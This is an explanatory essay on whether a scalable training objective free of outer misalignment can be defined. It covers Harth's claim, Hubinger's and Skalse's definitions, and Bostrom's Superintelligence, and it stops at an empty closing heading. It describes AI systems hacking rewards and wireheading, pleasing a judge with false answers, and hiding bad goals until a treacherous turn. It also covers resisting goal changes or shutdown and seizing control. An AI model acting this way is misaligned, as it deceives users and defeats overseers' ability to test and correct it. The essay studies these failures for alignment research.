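# Can a scalable training procedure free of outer misalignment be defined? The question and the argument of Superintelligence

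## The claim and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what their designers want. Part of the field deals with training, the stage in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a model until it scores well on a chosen measure. If the measure poorly matches what the designers want, a model can score well without doing what they want. How hard is it to find a measure that does match?

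Rafael Harth's LessWrong post *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (15 November 2020) explains two training schemes to newcomers. Harth begins by asking why anyone needs elaborate schemes at all, and answers: "It is hard to define a scalable training procedure that is not outer-misaligned." He thinks a charitable reader can find this claim at the centre of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a source of classical arguments for the danger of AI.

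Harth explains "outer-misaligned" only roughly and does not explain "scalable" or "define". The claim is plainly false on some readings of those words, so they need precise definitions before any evidence can support or undermine it.

### Training, and two ways it can miss

Programmers train a modern model instead of writing out its behaviour by hand. They specify an objective, meant to capture what they want the system to do, and a learning algorithm that optimises the system for it (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, 2019). The model is usually a neural network, a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together determine the output for each input.

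In each cycle of training, the model receives an input and produces an output. The objective turns that output into a number, either a loss, which training pushes down, or a reward, which training pushes up. An update rule, normally some form of gradient descent, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the number. After many cycles, the parameters reach values that score well. The programmers choose the objective, the data and the update rule, but not the parameter values. Those choices, together with any human input along the way, make up the training procedure.

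Suppose a company trains a system to maximise the number of paperclips in the world, and training works perfectly. The system then makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, which scores best on the objective but is not what anyone wanted. This mismatch between the objective and what the designers want is called outer misalignment.

Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze, the doors happen to be red. The agent is then placed in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. It may go to the doors, or it may competently navigate to the red objects, because reaching something red earned the same reward throughout training. If it pursues the red objects, it is an example of inner misalignment, in which the training objective is right but the agent learns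 to pursue a different one. Hubinger and colleagues also compare this to evolution, though they warn that the comparison is only an analogy. Selection favoured organisms that spread their genes, but it produced humans, some of whom decide not to have children.

The fixes also differ. Training the agent on mazes with blue doors would help, without any change to the reward. More or better training on paperclips makes things worse, because it brings the system closer to what nobody wanted.

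Hubinger and colleagues coined "inner alignment" for the case where the trained network itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal goal. Many later writers use the term for any gap between the objective and what the model pursues, and this wider sense is more convenient here. Alex Turner, in an essay summarised in CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), argues against organising the problem around the split between inner and outer alignment at all. Harth's claim presupposes the split and concerns only outer alignment. He says explicitly that a scheme with a good objective could still produce a bad model.

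### Two bad objectives and a good one

Harth gives two examples of objectives he considers outer-misaligned. A GPT-3-style language model is trained to predict the most likely next word, an objective that doesn't include being useful or friendly. A question-answering system that uses reinforcement learning is trained on how much a human likes its answers. Its designers wanted true and useful answers, but a human can like an answer that is neither.

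He uses the board game Go as a contrast. Fixed rules determine who has won, so a short program or a beginner with a rulebook can score a game between players far stronger than any human. The training signal therefore stays correct however good the system gets.

Most work that people want from an AI system does not come with such a rulebook. Harth gives the example of a system that makes long-term economic decisions. It takes years to see how good such a decision was, and training cannot wait that long for each score. A human or another model, called the judge, therefore has to estimate in advance how good the decision is. The difficulty begins when the system understands the decision better than the judge does. This worry predates Harth. *Iterated Amplification and Debate* (2019), a set of slides from the Future of Life Institute, states under the heading "Human feedback is not scalable"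 that once AI systems pass the human level, their behaviour may be too complex for humans to judge or to perform themselves.

### "Outer-misaligned"

Harth's own gloss is that outer alignment means aligning the training signal or training data with what we want. That conveys the idea but gives no way to decide a disputed case. Six days earlier Evan Hubinger had published a sharper definition in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a post to which Harth's guide links. An objective is outer-aligned, on this definition, if all models that perform optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, are aligned. Write L for the loss and L(M) for the loss of a model M. Then:

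Opt(L) = { M : L(M) ≤ L(M′) for every model M′ }

L is outer-aligned if and only if every M in Opt(L) is intent-aligned.

Hubinger calls a model "intent-aligned" if, roughly, it would take no action that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic if it achieved, without mistakes, the aim one would infer from its behaviour. He uses "perfect training and infinite data" to mean that the model has the best possible loss on every data point it ever encounters. This condition excludes the red-door kind of failure and leaves only a question about the objective, since an agent that walks past a blue door is not performing optimally in that maze.

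The test applies to every optimal model, so a single dangerous one is enough for failure. Read literally, this could make the test impossible to pass. Any optimal model could have a twin that gives the same outputs but also, while running, breaks into the computer that hosts it. If the loss depends only on the outputs, the twin is optimal too. The usual solution is to stipulate which channels count. *Prediction can be outer aligned at optimum*, an essay applying Hubinger's definition that prompted a long discussion of this problem, ignores side channels when asking what the optimum is. The stipulation is reasonable, but it means that an objective passes the test only relative to assumptions about what the system can do.

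A more practical limit on the test is that real training stops short of the optimum. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a different test, which doesn't assume that training will find the best policy (a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation). It compares a proxy reward, the one used in training, with the true reward. The pair is "hackable" if the proxy ranks some policy above another and the true reward ranks those two the other way round.

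Their example of a household robot shows that the tests can give different results. The robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 3. The proxy gives 1 for each room. Cleaning all three is the best policy by both the proxy and the true values, so the proxy passes Hubinger's test. But the proxy is still hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher on it than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1) and has a lower true value (2.5 against 3). A robot that has not yet reached the best policy could therefore improve its proxy score while doing a worse job.

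For a constant reward, the results under the two definitions are reversed. A constant reward never ranks one policy above another, so it is unhackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues, whatever the true reward is. It fails Hubinger's test because every model is optimal on it, including murderous ones. A network trained on a constant reward would get no signal to update on, so it would stay at its random starting values and output noise. The network would be harmless and useless, but its harmlessness would not be due to the objective.

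Hubinger's test fits Harth's claim better. The test is whether getting exactly what one trained for would be acceptable, which is the issue in both of Harth's examples. It is also more relevant for more capable systems, because they can come closer to the optimum.

### "Scalable"

A scalable procedure must, among other things, produce alignment that survives growth in capability, including growth past the people who supervise the training. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes outer alignment itself as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than the overseer. As long as humans can read a transcript and tell whether something is wrong with it, they have ground truth and can fix what they find. They have no ground truth for a system more capable than they are, because its faults may be too subtle for them to catch.

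That condition alone is too weak. For example, an objective could assign a loss of 0 to a blank output and 1 to anything else. Every optimal model would then stay silent, however capable it was, and (side channels aside) no one would judge silence catastrophic. The objective therefore passes Hubinger's test, and a programmer can write it in one line. If this counts as a scalable training procedure, defining one is easy and Harth's claim is trivially false.

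The silent model is useless. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, makes the same objection to the proposal to "do nothing", which is quite safe but doesn't change what other developers will build. He therefore asks that proposals also be competitive, in two ways. A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could carry it out without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. The silence objective is about as easy to train on as an objective can be, but it fails completely on performance.

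Reading the two kinds of competitiveness into the word "scalable" is an interpretation, because the guide lists them as separate requirements alongside outer and inner alignment. But it is hard to see what else could make the claim defensible, and Harth clearly has useful systems in mind, since he describes both schemes in his guide as designed to scale up to superintelligence.

A more serious example is a model trained to imitate one careful, well-meaning person by minimising the difference between its outputs and hers. The optimal model does what she would do on every input. The objective is therefore aligned if she is trustworthy across all those inputs, which is a real assumption because some will be unlike anything she has met. Anyone with enough recordings of her work could run the procedure. The model may answer in milliseconds a question that took her hours, and many copies can run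 at once. However, a more powerful network trained on this objective only imitates her more closely, so no single answer is better than she could give. If a rival's system can do things that she cannot, the imitator performs worse. Much of the later work on training schemes tries to keep the safety of imitation while exceeding the ability of the person imitated.

Both kinds of competitiveness are matters of degree and depend on the competition. A safe procedure may be good enough if it costs a little more than the unsafe one, but not if it costs a thousand times more. Harth doubts that debate, one of his two favoured schemes, would be training-competitive in its basic form, because a human has to take part in every round. A second model would have to stand in for the human, which he notes brings its own difficulties. A scheme can therefore do well on outer alignment but, as it stands, not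 count as a scalable procedure in the full sense.

### "Define"

Harth speaks of "a formalized training scheme", and the natural standard for one is that a team could run it as written, so a computer or a person must be able to do every step. "Train the model to do what is good" does not define a training procedure, because nobody could carry it out.

The components of a training procedure may include people. In a procedure that Hubinger writes as Amp(M), a human answers a question and may consult a model M while doing so. Training then pushes M to give the answers that the human gave with its help. The procedure doesn't express the human's judgement as a formula, but people could already carry out every step. Excluding human components would make the claim much easier to defend but much less interesting, because it would then say little more than that human values are hard to write in code.

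The requirement that someone could run the procedure also distinguishes Harth's claim from the claim that no aligned objective exists. Such objectives do exist in one mathematical sense. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Jan Leike and others that a reward function can, in principle, make any desired behaviour optimal. For example, the reward could be 1 whenever the system takes the action an ideal system would take in that situation, and 0 otherwise, which would make the ideal behaviour optimal. But writing down this reward function would require already knowing the ideal action in every situation.

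There are proofs of non-existence in this area, but for a stronger demand. Skalse and colleagues showed that if the set of possible policies is rich enough (the set of all policies that may randomise their actions will do), then a proxy that is unhackable with respect to the true reward must either be trivial, like the constant reward, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The exception is a true reward that is itself trivial. The reason is geometric. The score of a policy is

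J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a) measures how often the policy π takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. So the score is linear in the visit counts F. Treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each non-trivial reward has one direction of steepest improvement. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small step goes up on one and down on the other. In a rich enough set there is a policy at the far end of that step, and the pair is hackable.

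*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of the companion theorem: for any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Neither theorem settles Harth's claim, because both concern agreement over the whole ranking of policies, while the claim, read through Hubinger's test, concerns only the top of that ranking.

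Harth says that finding a working scheme is "hard", which is weaker than "impossible" and different from "nobody has done it yet". A working scheme announced tomorrow would prove that one exists, but finding it would still have been hard if it had taken the field decades.

### Three verdicts on an objective

People who discuss a particular scheme often fail to distinguish between saying that it is aligned and saying that nobody has found anything wrong with it. Because Hubinger's test covers all optimal models, a critic can show that an objective is misaligned with one dangerous optimal model, while a defender needs an argument that covers every optimal model, including behaviour that nobody has thought of. Many objectives have not been shown to be either aligned or misaligned, and one of these may have escaped refutation because it is sound or because few people have tried to refute it.

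Harth's main reason for believing the claim is that people took a long time to find a formalised scheme that is "not clearly outer-misaligned". He credits two schemes, iterated amplification and debate, with getting that far. He says that they "may be outer-aligned", and in his side-by-side comparison that they may or may not be, but he does not say that anyone has shown either to be aligned. His evidence concerns how hard it is to find a scheme with no obvious flaw, whereas the claim concerns schemes that are free of misalignment. Finding a scheme free of misalignment must be at least as hard, since any such scheme is also not clearly misaligned.

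His two examples get different results under the test. Rewarding answers that a human likes fails it, if we grant only that the most pleasing answer to some questions is false. The optimal model always gives the false answer to those questions, and people who learned that a system was giving them false answers about their health or savings would judge it bad.

Next-word prediction is a less clear case of outer misalignment than Harth suggests. He objects that the objective contains nothing about being useful or friendly. But the silence objective contains nothing about friendliness either, and it is free of outer misalignment. Usefulness belongs under performance competitiveness. Next-word prediction is outer misaligned if some perfect predictor is dangerous, and *Prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* argues that for many prediction tasks none is. A model that answers every science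 question correctly cannot work against anybody, because it would have to give a wrong answer to do so.

The same essay concedes that the argument is harder to make precise for text. The internet text on which GPT-3 trained is tiny compared with all the prompts that someone could type, and most of those prompts have no recorded next word. To say what a perfect predictor would do, one must imagine a far larger body of text that supplies the right answers, and the essay offers several incompatible ways to do so. It also allows that prediction may be misaligned when the predictions influence the events, because a model could then lower its loss by steering people toward a more predictable world. It is defensible to say that next-word prediction in general has not been shown to be misaligned.

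Go is too narrow to be a counterexample to Harth's claim, although its objective is easy to write and the signal stays accurate beyond human level. If the system can only place stones, the optimal models play perfect Go and hurt nobody. But Hubinger's performance competitiveness concerns the jobs that people want general AI to do, and winning board games is a very small part of them.

The word "aligned" may not apply to a system this narrow. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* attributes this doubt to the history of the terms. When people spoke of general AI, outer alignment meant writing down an objective for all of human values, but for a narrow system, getting the task right seems sufficient. A commenter on the prediction essay asked whether an image classifier is still outer-aligned if its objective swaps the labels for dogs and cats. The commenter argued that the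 question is empty if the classifier has no unsafe action available, and that if it can affect the world in other ways, its optimum is to seize control and feed itself pictures whose labels it already knows.

The same reasoning applies to Go, where an unconfined system could win by choosing or disabling its opponents. The Go objective passes because the system is restricted to the board. A system that makes economic decisions for a country is useful only to the extent that its outputs affect the outside world, so its designers cannot make its objective pass by restricting it.

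## What Superintelligence argues, and whether it supports the claim

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers what would happen if people built machines that surpass human brains in general intelligence. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford at the time. In a journal review, Brundage wrote that he thought the book was by far the best work on the subject up to then. Critics of the classical arguments for AI risk often start from it.

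Most of the book's examples involve programmers who give a machine a goal, but Harth's claim is about training procedures. The examples therefore support the claim only if they still work when a training objective replaces the goal.

### The argument for catastrophe

The main argument runs from chapter 5 to chapter 8 and begins with how one system could gain power. If machine intelligence rises from about the human level to far above it at a fast or even moderate pace, one project will probably get far ahead of the others. Bostrom calls a large enough lead a decisive strategic advantage. A system with this advantage could take control of the future and stop any rival from arising.

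In chapter 7, Bostrom considers what such a system would want. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the system pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A brilliant planner could therefore care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom adds that such a goal would be easier to install than a humane one, so a programmer in a hurry would choose the simpler goal. It is easy to write code that counts how many digits of pi a machine has calculated, but hard to write code that reliably measures human flourishing.

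The instrumental convergence thesis, also in chapter 7, is that systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi could compute more of them with more computers, and couldn't compute any if someone switched it off. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises.

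Chapter 8 combines these points. The first superintelligence may be able to shape the future, could easily have a goal unrelated to human welfare, and would probably have reasons to acquire resources without limit. Humans might threaten its plans and are made of atoms it could use, so human extinction could easily follow. Bostrom hedges every step and says that some questions remain open, chiefly whether a project could keep its system from gaining the decisive advantage or give it better goals.

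Superintelligence argues that developers can't ensure a system is safe by testing it in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. A system with bad goals, if it is clever enough, would see that behaving well will get it out sooner, so we should expect good behaviour under test from friendly and unfriendly systems alike. Once the unfriendly system is too strong for anyone to stop, it has no more reason to pretend. The book calls this the treacherous turn.

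A treacherous turn can also happen without any initial pretence. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and making money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier. The system behaved honestly in the earlier tests, but the developers could not learn from them how it would act once it had more options.

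### Perverse instantiation

The electrodes are an example of what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, where a system satisfies the stated goal in a way that violates the intentions of whoever stated it. His simplest case is the goal "Make us smile", which a superintelligence could achieve by paralysing human facial muscles into permanent smiles. If the programmers then forbade direct interference with those muscles, the system could instead stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

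A superintelligence would know what the programmers meant, but this wouldn't change its goal, which is to produce smiles. Their intentions would matter to it only as far as knowing them is useful, for instance in hiding its plans from them.

Bostrom describes a goal inside a finished machine, but the example also applies to training. Suppose a company trains a system and scores it by how much people smile. With perfect training, a model that can paralyse faces into smiles would score higher than one that tells jokes. At least one optimal model is therefore dangerous, so the objective fails Hubinger's test. Read this way, each perverse instantiation is a counterexample to one particular objective.

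A pile of counterexamples doesn't show that the next objective will fail too. The book's paperclip examples are better evidence that good objectives are hard to find, because there the designer keeps repairing the goal:

- The machine is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips.
- It is to make at least one million. It can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it makes more in case some don't count.
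- It is to make exactly one million. It stops making paperclips but counts and inspects them forever, and builds more computers to look for mistakes it may have missed.
- It is to make between 999,000 and 1,001,000. It still cannot be certain that it has hit the range, so the checking continues.

The problem in the last three cases is that the goal rewards certainty but includes no penalty for what the machine does to achieve it. Suppose a machine that stops after its millionth paperclip has a one in a billion chance of having miscounted, and that covering a continent with checking equipment would reduce this to one in a trillion. An objective that scores only the probability of success ranks covering the continent above stopping.

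Bostrom also considers a machine that accepts the first plan it finds with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. It might build one factory and stop, but the first plan it finds could equally be the one that maximises the chance of success, which also passes the threshold.

Bostrom concludes that it is much easier to believe one has found a solution than to find one. Even when careful people can find no perverse instantiation of a goal, a superintelligence may find one. This is the closest chapter 8 comes to Harth's claim, but Bostrom does not conclude that a safe goal is impossible, and he mentions penalties for excessive impact on the world as one possible remedy.

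### Loading values into a machine

Chapter 12 discusses what Bostrom calls the value-loading problem, which is how to get a value into an artificial agent so that the agent pursues it as a final goal. Timing makes this harder because an unintelligent system may be unable to represent any value people care about, while a superintelligent one may resist attempts to change its goals.

The most direct method is to write the value out in code. Nobody can list every possible situation and say how good it is, so the programmer needs a general formula, called a utility function, that assigns a number to each possible state of the world. If the value is happiness, the programmer can't just define it as enjoyment or fulfilment, because those words need definitions too. The definition must ultimately be written in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of computer memory. Bostrom thinks this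 is hopeless for any plausible human value in a system meant to act on its own as a superintelligence. He then looks at seven alternatives.

One method is to imitate evolution, by generating many candidate systems and keeping those that score best on some measure. This resembles modern training more than anything else in the chapter, since both are searches guided by a score. Bostrom warns that the search may find a system that meets the formal criterion but not the expectations behind it. A criterion that captured everything people care about would remove the risk, but finding one is the problem the method was supposed to solve. Apart from the word "scalable", this argument is nearly Harth's claim. Bostrom also worries that evolving minds in a computer could cause suffering on a huge scale.

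Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards. At step k, an ideal agent of this kind chooses the action with the highest expected value of

r_k + r_(k+1) + … + r_m,

where each r is the reward received at one step and m is the last step. The agent learns which actions lead to reward, but its final goal remains reward itself. Once it can take over the mechanism that delivers the reward, it can set the signal to maximum, which Bostrom calls wireheading. He assumes here that the agent wants reward, and the maze agent that heads for red objects shows that training may produce some other goal. But Hubinger's test doesn't need that assumption. If the objective is the reward signal as received, a model that seizes the signal scores best, whatever its motives.

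One way around wireheading is to replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over the agent's entire history, which could penalise histories in which the agent deceives itself. But someone would then have to write that utility function, which is the original problem.

Humans acquire their values partly from experience, so perhaps a machine could too. Bostrom calls this associative value accretion. A child is born with simple preferences and a disposition to form new ones, and may come to care deeply about a particular person. But evolution took a long time to produce the mechanism, which probably depends on details of the human brain. A machine might also switch the mechanism off to protect the goals it already had.

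Motivational scaffolding gives a young system simple temporary goals, which the programmers replace when the system can understand better ones. The temporary goals are still the system's final goals, so it has a reason to stop anyone from replacing them. The programmers can limit its abilities or make it welcome their corrections, but they fail if it becomes too powerful before they replace its goals.

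Bostrom is most hopeful about value learning, in which the final goal stays fixed but the system starts out uncertain about what that goal requires. Imagine that someone writes down a set of values, seals them in an envelope, and tells a machine to realise whatever values the envelope contains. The machine can make guesses from what it knows about people and improve them as it learns more. Formally, it chooses the action y that maximises

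Σ_w P(w | E, y) · Σ_U U(w) · P(V(U) | w).

Here w is a possible world, E is the machine's evidence, and U is a candidate utility function. V(U) is the statement that U is the right utility function, which here means that it matches the letter. The machine averages over its uncertainty about both the world and what it ought to value.

A small example shows why such a machine would be cautious. Suppose it assigns a 70 per cent chance that the letter contains an instruction to reduce suffering and a 30 per cent chance that it contains one to protect wilderness. Acting on the right value is worth 10 and acting on the wrong one is worth 0, so acting on its best guess has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. If opening the envelope first reduces the value by 1, the machine gets 9 whichever instruction the letter contains, so it opens the envelope. For the same reason, it would avoid destroying things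 that might turn out to matter.

The formula leaves V undefined, and defining it is the hard part. The machine needs a rule for what counts as evidence about the right values. If the rule refers to the letter without specifying the time, the machine could replace the letter with one that is easier to satisfy. Real human values are not written in a letter, so the machine would have to infer them from something like human brains. It must also keep the same goal while its understanding of the world changes completely. Bostrom therefore describes value learning as a research program and not yet an available technique.

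Bostrom outlines two "half-baked" ideas for defining V. One, which he calls the Hail Mary, is to have the machine do what it thinks superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would want. The other, from Paul Christiano, who later developed iterated amplification, is to record extensive data about how one person responds to inputs and define a model of her as the simplest mathematical model that fits the data. V would then pick out the utility function that this person would write down if she had unlimited computing power, enough to run huge numbers of copies of herself as assistants. The definition is precise even though nobody could compute the result.

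The remaining two methods start from minds that already have human values. Emulation modulation uses the digital equivalent of drugs to adjust the motives of a whole brain emulation, which is a detailed copy of a human brain running on a computer. Institution design arranges many such minds so that they check one another, for example by having unenhanced members study the effects of each enhancement before others receive it. Neither method is a procedure for training an ordinary neural network.

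Even a perfect technique for loading values would leave open which values to load. Bostrom addresses this question in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, where he discusses indirect normativity. Under this approach, people would specify a process for finding the values and let the superintelligence do much of the work, since they may not know what they truly want or what is good for them. The best-known version, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (December 2014), Bostrom called it a candidate for a first-best solution but warned that it might be very difficult to implement. It describes a goal in words, but no team could yet run it as a training procedure.

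### Three readings of the book

Harth reads the book as primarily defending his claim. This reading fits chapter 12 and the discussion of perverse instantiation well, but it leaves out much of the book, including how fast machine intelligence might grow, what happens if several superintelligences compete, and what governments and researchers should do.

A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, draws on notes about chapter 8 to give a fuller reconstruction in six steps. The first is that people can build AI much smarter than humans. Second, the process could become self-reinforcing. Third, a superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Fourth, by orthogonality, it would not necessarily share human interests. Fifth, by instrumental convergence, it would then probably take over the world. Sixth, because of the treacherous turn, tests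 could not reliably reveal the danger in advance. The commenter complains that several of these steps are only claims that something "could" happen.

Harth's claim is not among the six steps. Orthogonality allows a superintelligence to have bad goals, but its designers will presumably try to give it good ones, so the argument needs a reason to expect them to fail. Bostrom says that a random or simplistic goal is likely only "absent a special effort", and Harth's claim offers a reason why a special effort might not be enough. The other steps address different questions. The decisive advantage makes a failure more serious, and the treacherous turn is mainly about whether developers would notice a failure in time.

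The commenter was replying to Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued that the book has aged poorly. She reads Bostrom as mostly assuming that people would program values into a machine by hand and would get them wrong because human values are complex. She says this doesn't apply to modern systems, which learn values from human-generated data. The commenter objected that the book does discuss value learning and pointed to chapter 13. Belrose answered that she had written "mostly" because she knew about the discussion in chapter 12. She cited the right chapter, since value learning has its own part of chapter 12 and chapter 13 is about which values to choose.

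Belrose is wrong if she means that Bostrom expected hand-coding to work or saw no alternative. Near the start of chapter 12, he dismisses hand-coding for complex values, and he spends the rest of the chapter on other methods. But she has a point about the examples in chapter 8, where someone states a goal and the machine pursues it. Even value learning, as he describes it, requires someone to define V. Belrose also says he had in mind systems that infer a person's goals from evidence, not anything like language models or imitation learning. Christiano's idea of modelling a person from recorded behaviour is at least a partial exception. Whether the knowledge of human values in today's language models answers the argument is a separate question from what Bostrom wrote in 2014.

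### The claim and the catastrophe

Even if Harth is right that every known scalable procedure has a misaligned objective, catastrophe does not follow. A flawed objective may produce only a weak system, and Bostrom says that weak agents are easy to control and can do little damage. Developers might keep control of a stronger system, or decide not to build it. For this reason, *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024) treats the difficulty of controlling misaligned systems as a separate step in the argument. The argument in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a summary of the same work, also requires systems to reach a certain level of general capability and of goal-directedness (consistently steering toward particular outcomes). That level is lower than Bostrom's superintelligence, but a question-answering system that merely flatters its users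 would not reach it.

Even if Harth is wrong and a good objective is easy to define, catastrophe could still happen. The trained system might be inner-misaligned. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* lists badly designed training incentives as only one source of misaligned goals, alongside goals that change over time and goals that generalise badly to new situations. Careless developers might ignore the good objective because a simpler one gives impressive results sooner. In chapter 11, Bostrom also warns that in a world with several powerful systems, failed bargaining between them could end in fighting. Each system in such a conflict might be doing what its owners wanted.

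Harth's claim therefore matters to the argument for catastrophe but does not settle it either way. An objection to the decisive strategic advantage, such as evidence that progress will be gradual, can weaken the book's case for doom without affecting Harth's claim.

### The dispute of 2020

Harth mentions a debate "a few months back" about whether the classical arguments hold up. He doesn't say who took part, but the timing fits an interview that Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, gave to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2020. One of Garfinkel's objections is that facts about possible minds are weak evidence about the minds people will build. Almost all possible ways of assembling a car leave out the steering wheel, but the cars people build have one.

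He also argues that the classical arguments rely on an assumption he calls the process orthogonality thesis, the idea that making a system capable and giving it goals are separate jobs, as if engineers first built an intelligent machine and then loaded a utility function into it. In machine learning, the same training usually shapes both capabilities and goals. A system that learns to translate well is also learning to do something people want.

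Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, later made the assumption more precise and found that it holds better for some methods than others. It holds well for a simple game-playing program that searches through possible moves, since reversing the scores for winning and losing makes the program equally good at losing. It holds less well for the chess computer Deep Blue, because its designers built in many rules of thumb that are useful only for winning at chess. It holds even less well for ordinary training, because a very simple objective will never produce complex skills, and limited data may make some goals impossible to learn.

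But Ngo also describes a process in which capabilities and goals might again develop separately. Developers could first train a model on a huge body of text, which gives it most of its abilities, and then use a shorter stage of training to determine how it uses them. He says it is an open empirical question whether the stages divide so neatly. He also warns that it would not be reassuring in itself if process orthogonality failed, since the training that best produces intelligence might also produce dangerous goals. Systems that learn in rich environments might come to want resources and power for their own sake, because wanting them improved their scores.

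One defender of the classical arguments replied to Ngo that these arguments had been useful evidence against two views common at the time: that a smarter machine would automatically be good, and that it would do no harm unless someone gave it a reason to. The defender compared AI development to rolling a loaded die. If you learn that almost every symbol on the die is bad, when you had thought that only one was, you should worry more even though you know the die is loaded. Ngo replied that people had moved too quickly from showing that disaster was possible to calling it the default. He added that Bostrom states the instrumental convergence thesis for "a wide range" of goals, not the vast majority. He then conceded that Bostrom writes "almost any" just before stating it.

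The die is a poor comparison for Harth's purposes, because designers choose objectives deliberately. The useful question is whether the objectives they would choose have dangerous optima. Garfinkel's criticism makes this question more important, because if a system gets its goals from the same training that gives it its abilities, no one can simply load the right values afterwards, and more depends on the training procedure. His criticism also weakens the paperclip examples as evidence, because training on paperclip counts alone might never produce a system clever enough to be dangerous.

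Ngo mainly proposes separating claims about training from claims about deployment, when people use the trained system. He expects developers to train systems with human and automated feedback that rewards them for following instructions in ordinary language. After training, the objective would no longer play any part, and users would tell the system what to do. A commenter objected that many systems, such as the Go program KataGo, keep learning while in use, and Ngo agreed that the boundary would not be sharp.

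Under this distinction, "Make us smile" is an instruction given in deployment, and a well-trained system would understand it as a request for jokes. The training objective would instead be something like a score for following instructions as people intended. Harth's claim is about that score, and the judge who gives it can be fooled.

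## Prediction, human approval and measured results as objectives

The obvious ways to score a model during training are by how closely its output matches what people wrote, by how much a person approves of the output, or by a measured result such as sales or the number of software tests passed. Among these objectives, those that are safe at their optimum seem to produce a system about as able as a person, while those that make a system more capable than that seem to reward something other than what its designers want. If this were true of every possible objective, no procedure could be both aligned and competitive, which is a stronger claim than Harth's.

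### Imitating people

Imitating one careful person is safe if she is trustworthy, but it limits the system to answers as good as hers. An obvious improvement is to imitate many people. Let p(y) be the share of people who would give answer y to a question, and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. The usual loss is

−Σ p(y) log q(y),

which is lowest when q equals p. The optimal model therefore gives each answer as often as people do. If 70 per cent of people would put cold water on a burn and 30 per cent would put butter on it, the model recommends butter 30 per cent of the time. Choosing better teachers helps, and a developer who can pay for doctors gets doctors' answers.

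A model that imitates thousands of specialists can answer like a chemist on one prompt and like a tax lawyer on the next, so no single person matches its range. But each answer is one that some person might have given. If a user asks for a cure that nobody has found, the optimal model replies as people would, with a guess or an admission that nobody knows.

A developer can exceed this limit by having the imitator attempt the same problem many times and keeping the best attempt. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 3,000 attempts include at least one success about 95 per cent of the time. Someone or something still has to pick out the success, so the extra ability depends on how accurately the attempts are scored.

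### Earning a judge's approval

Suppose a person scores a model's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. She approves each answer that matches her beliefs, but her beliefs about 8 of the questions are false. An honest model, which always gives the true answer, earns 92 approvals. A pleasing model, which always gives the answer she believes, earns 100 by answering those 8 questions falsely, so the honest model is not optimal.

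| Questions the judge is wrong about | Approvals for the honest model | Approvals for the pleasing model | False answers from the pleasing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 at first | 92 | 100 | 8 |
| 3 after she studies | 97 | 100 | 3 |
| 40 on harder questions | 60 | 100 | 40 |

If the judge studies and corrects five of her mistakes, the pleasing model gives fewer false answers, but it still gets a higher score from her than the honest model. The honest model matches that score only when she is right about everything, and then the two models give the same answers. The problem is worse for harder questions, and people want advanced AI largely for questions they find hard.

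The example assumes that the pleasing model can predict which questions the judge gets wrong. Let e be the model's estimate of the chance that she believes the false answer to a given question. She approves the true answer with probability 1 − e and the false one with probability e, so the false answer is more likely to be approved only if e is above one half. A model that can estimate only her overall error rate has e = 0.08 on every question, so its best policy is always to give the true answer. Training on approval can therefore produce true answers from a weak model and false ones from a model that has learned to predict her mistakes.

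For the same reason, her error rate matters less than how predictable her errors are. If she believed the truth about all 100 questions but ticked the wrong box on 8 of them at random, no model could gain by lying. Letting her skip questions when she feels unsure does not help much, because people do not usually feel unsure about their false beliefs. A developer could replace her with a model that grades answers against written principles, but that model could make predictable mistakes too.

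Training on human approval can take a system further than training on imitation, because people can often recognise and reward a good design or a sound proof that they could not have produced. But once the work is too difficult for the judge to check, a model can still raise its score by becoming more persuasive. Many proposed schemes therefore try to help the judge evaluate the work.

### Counting results

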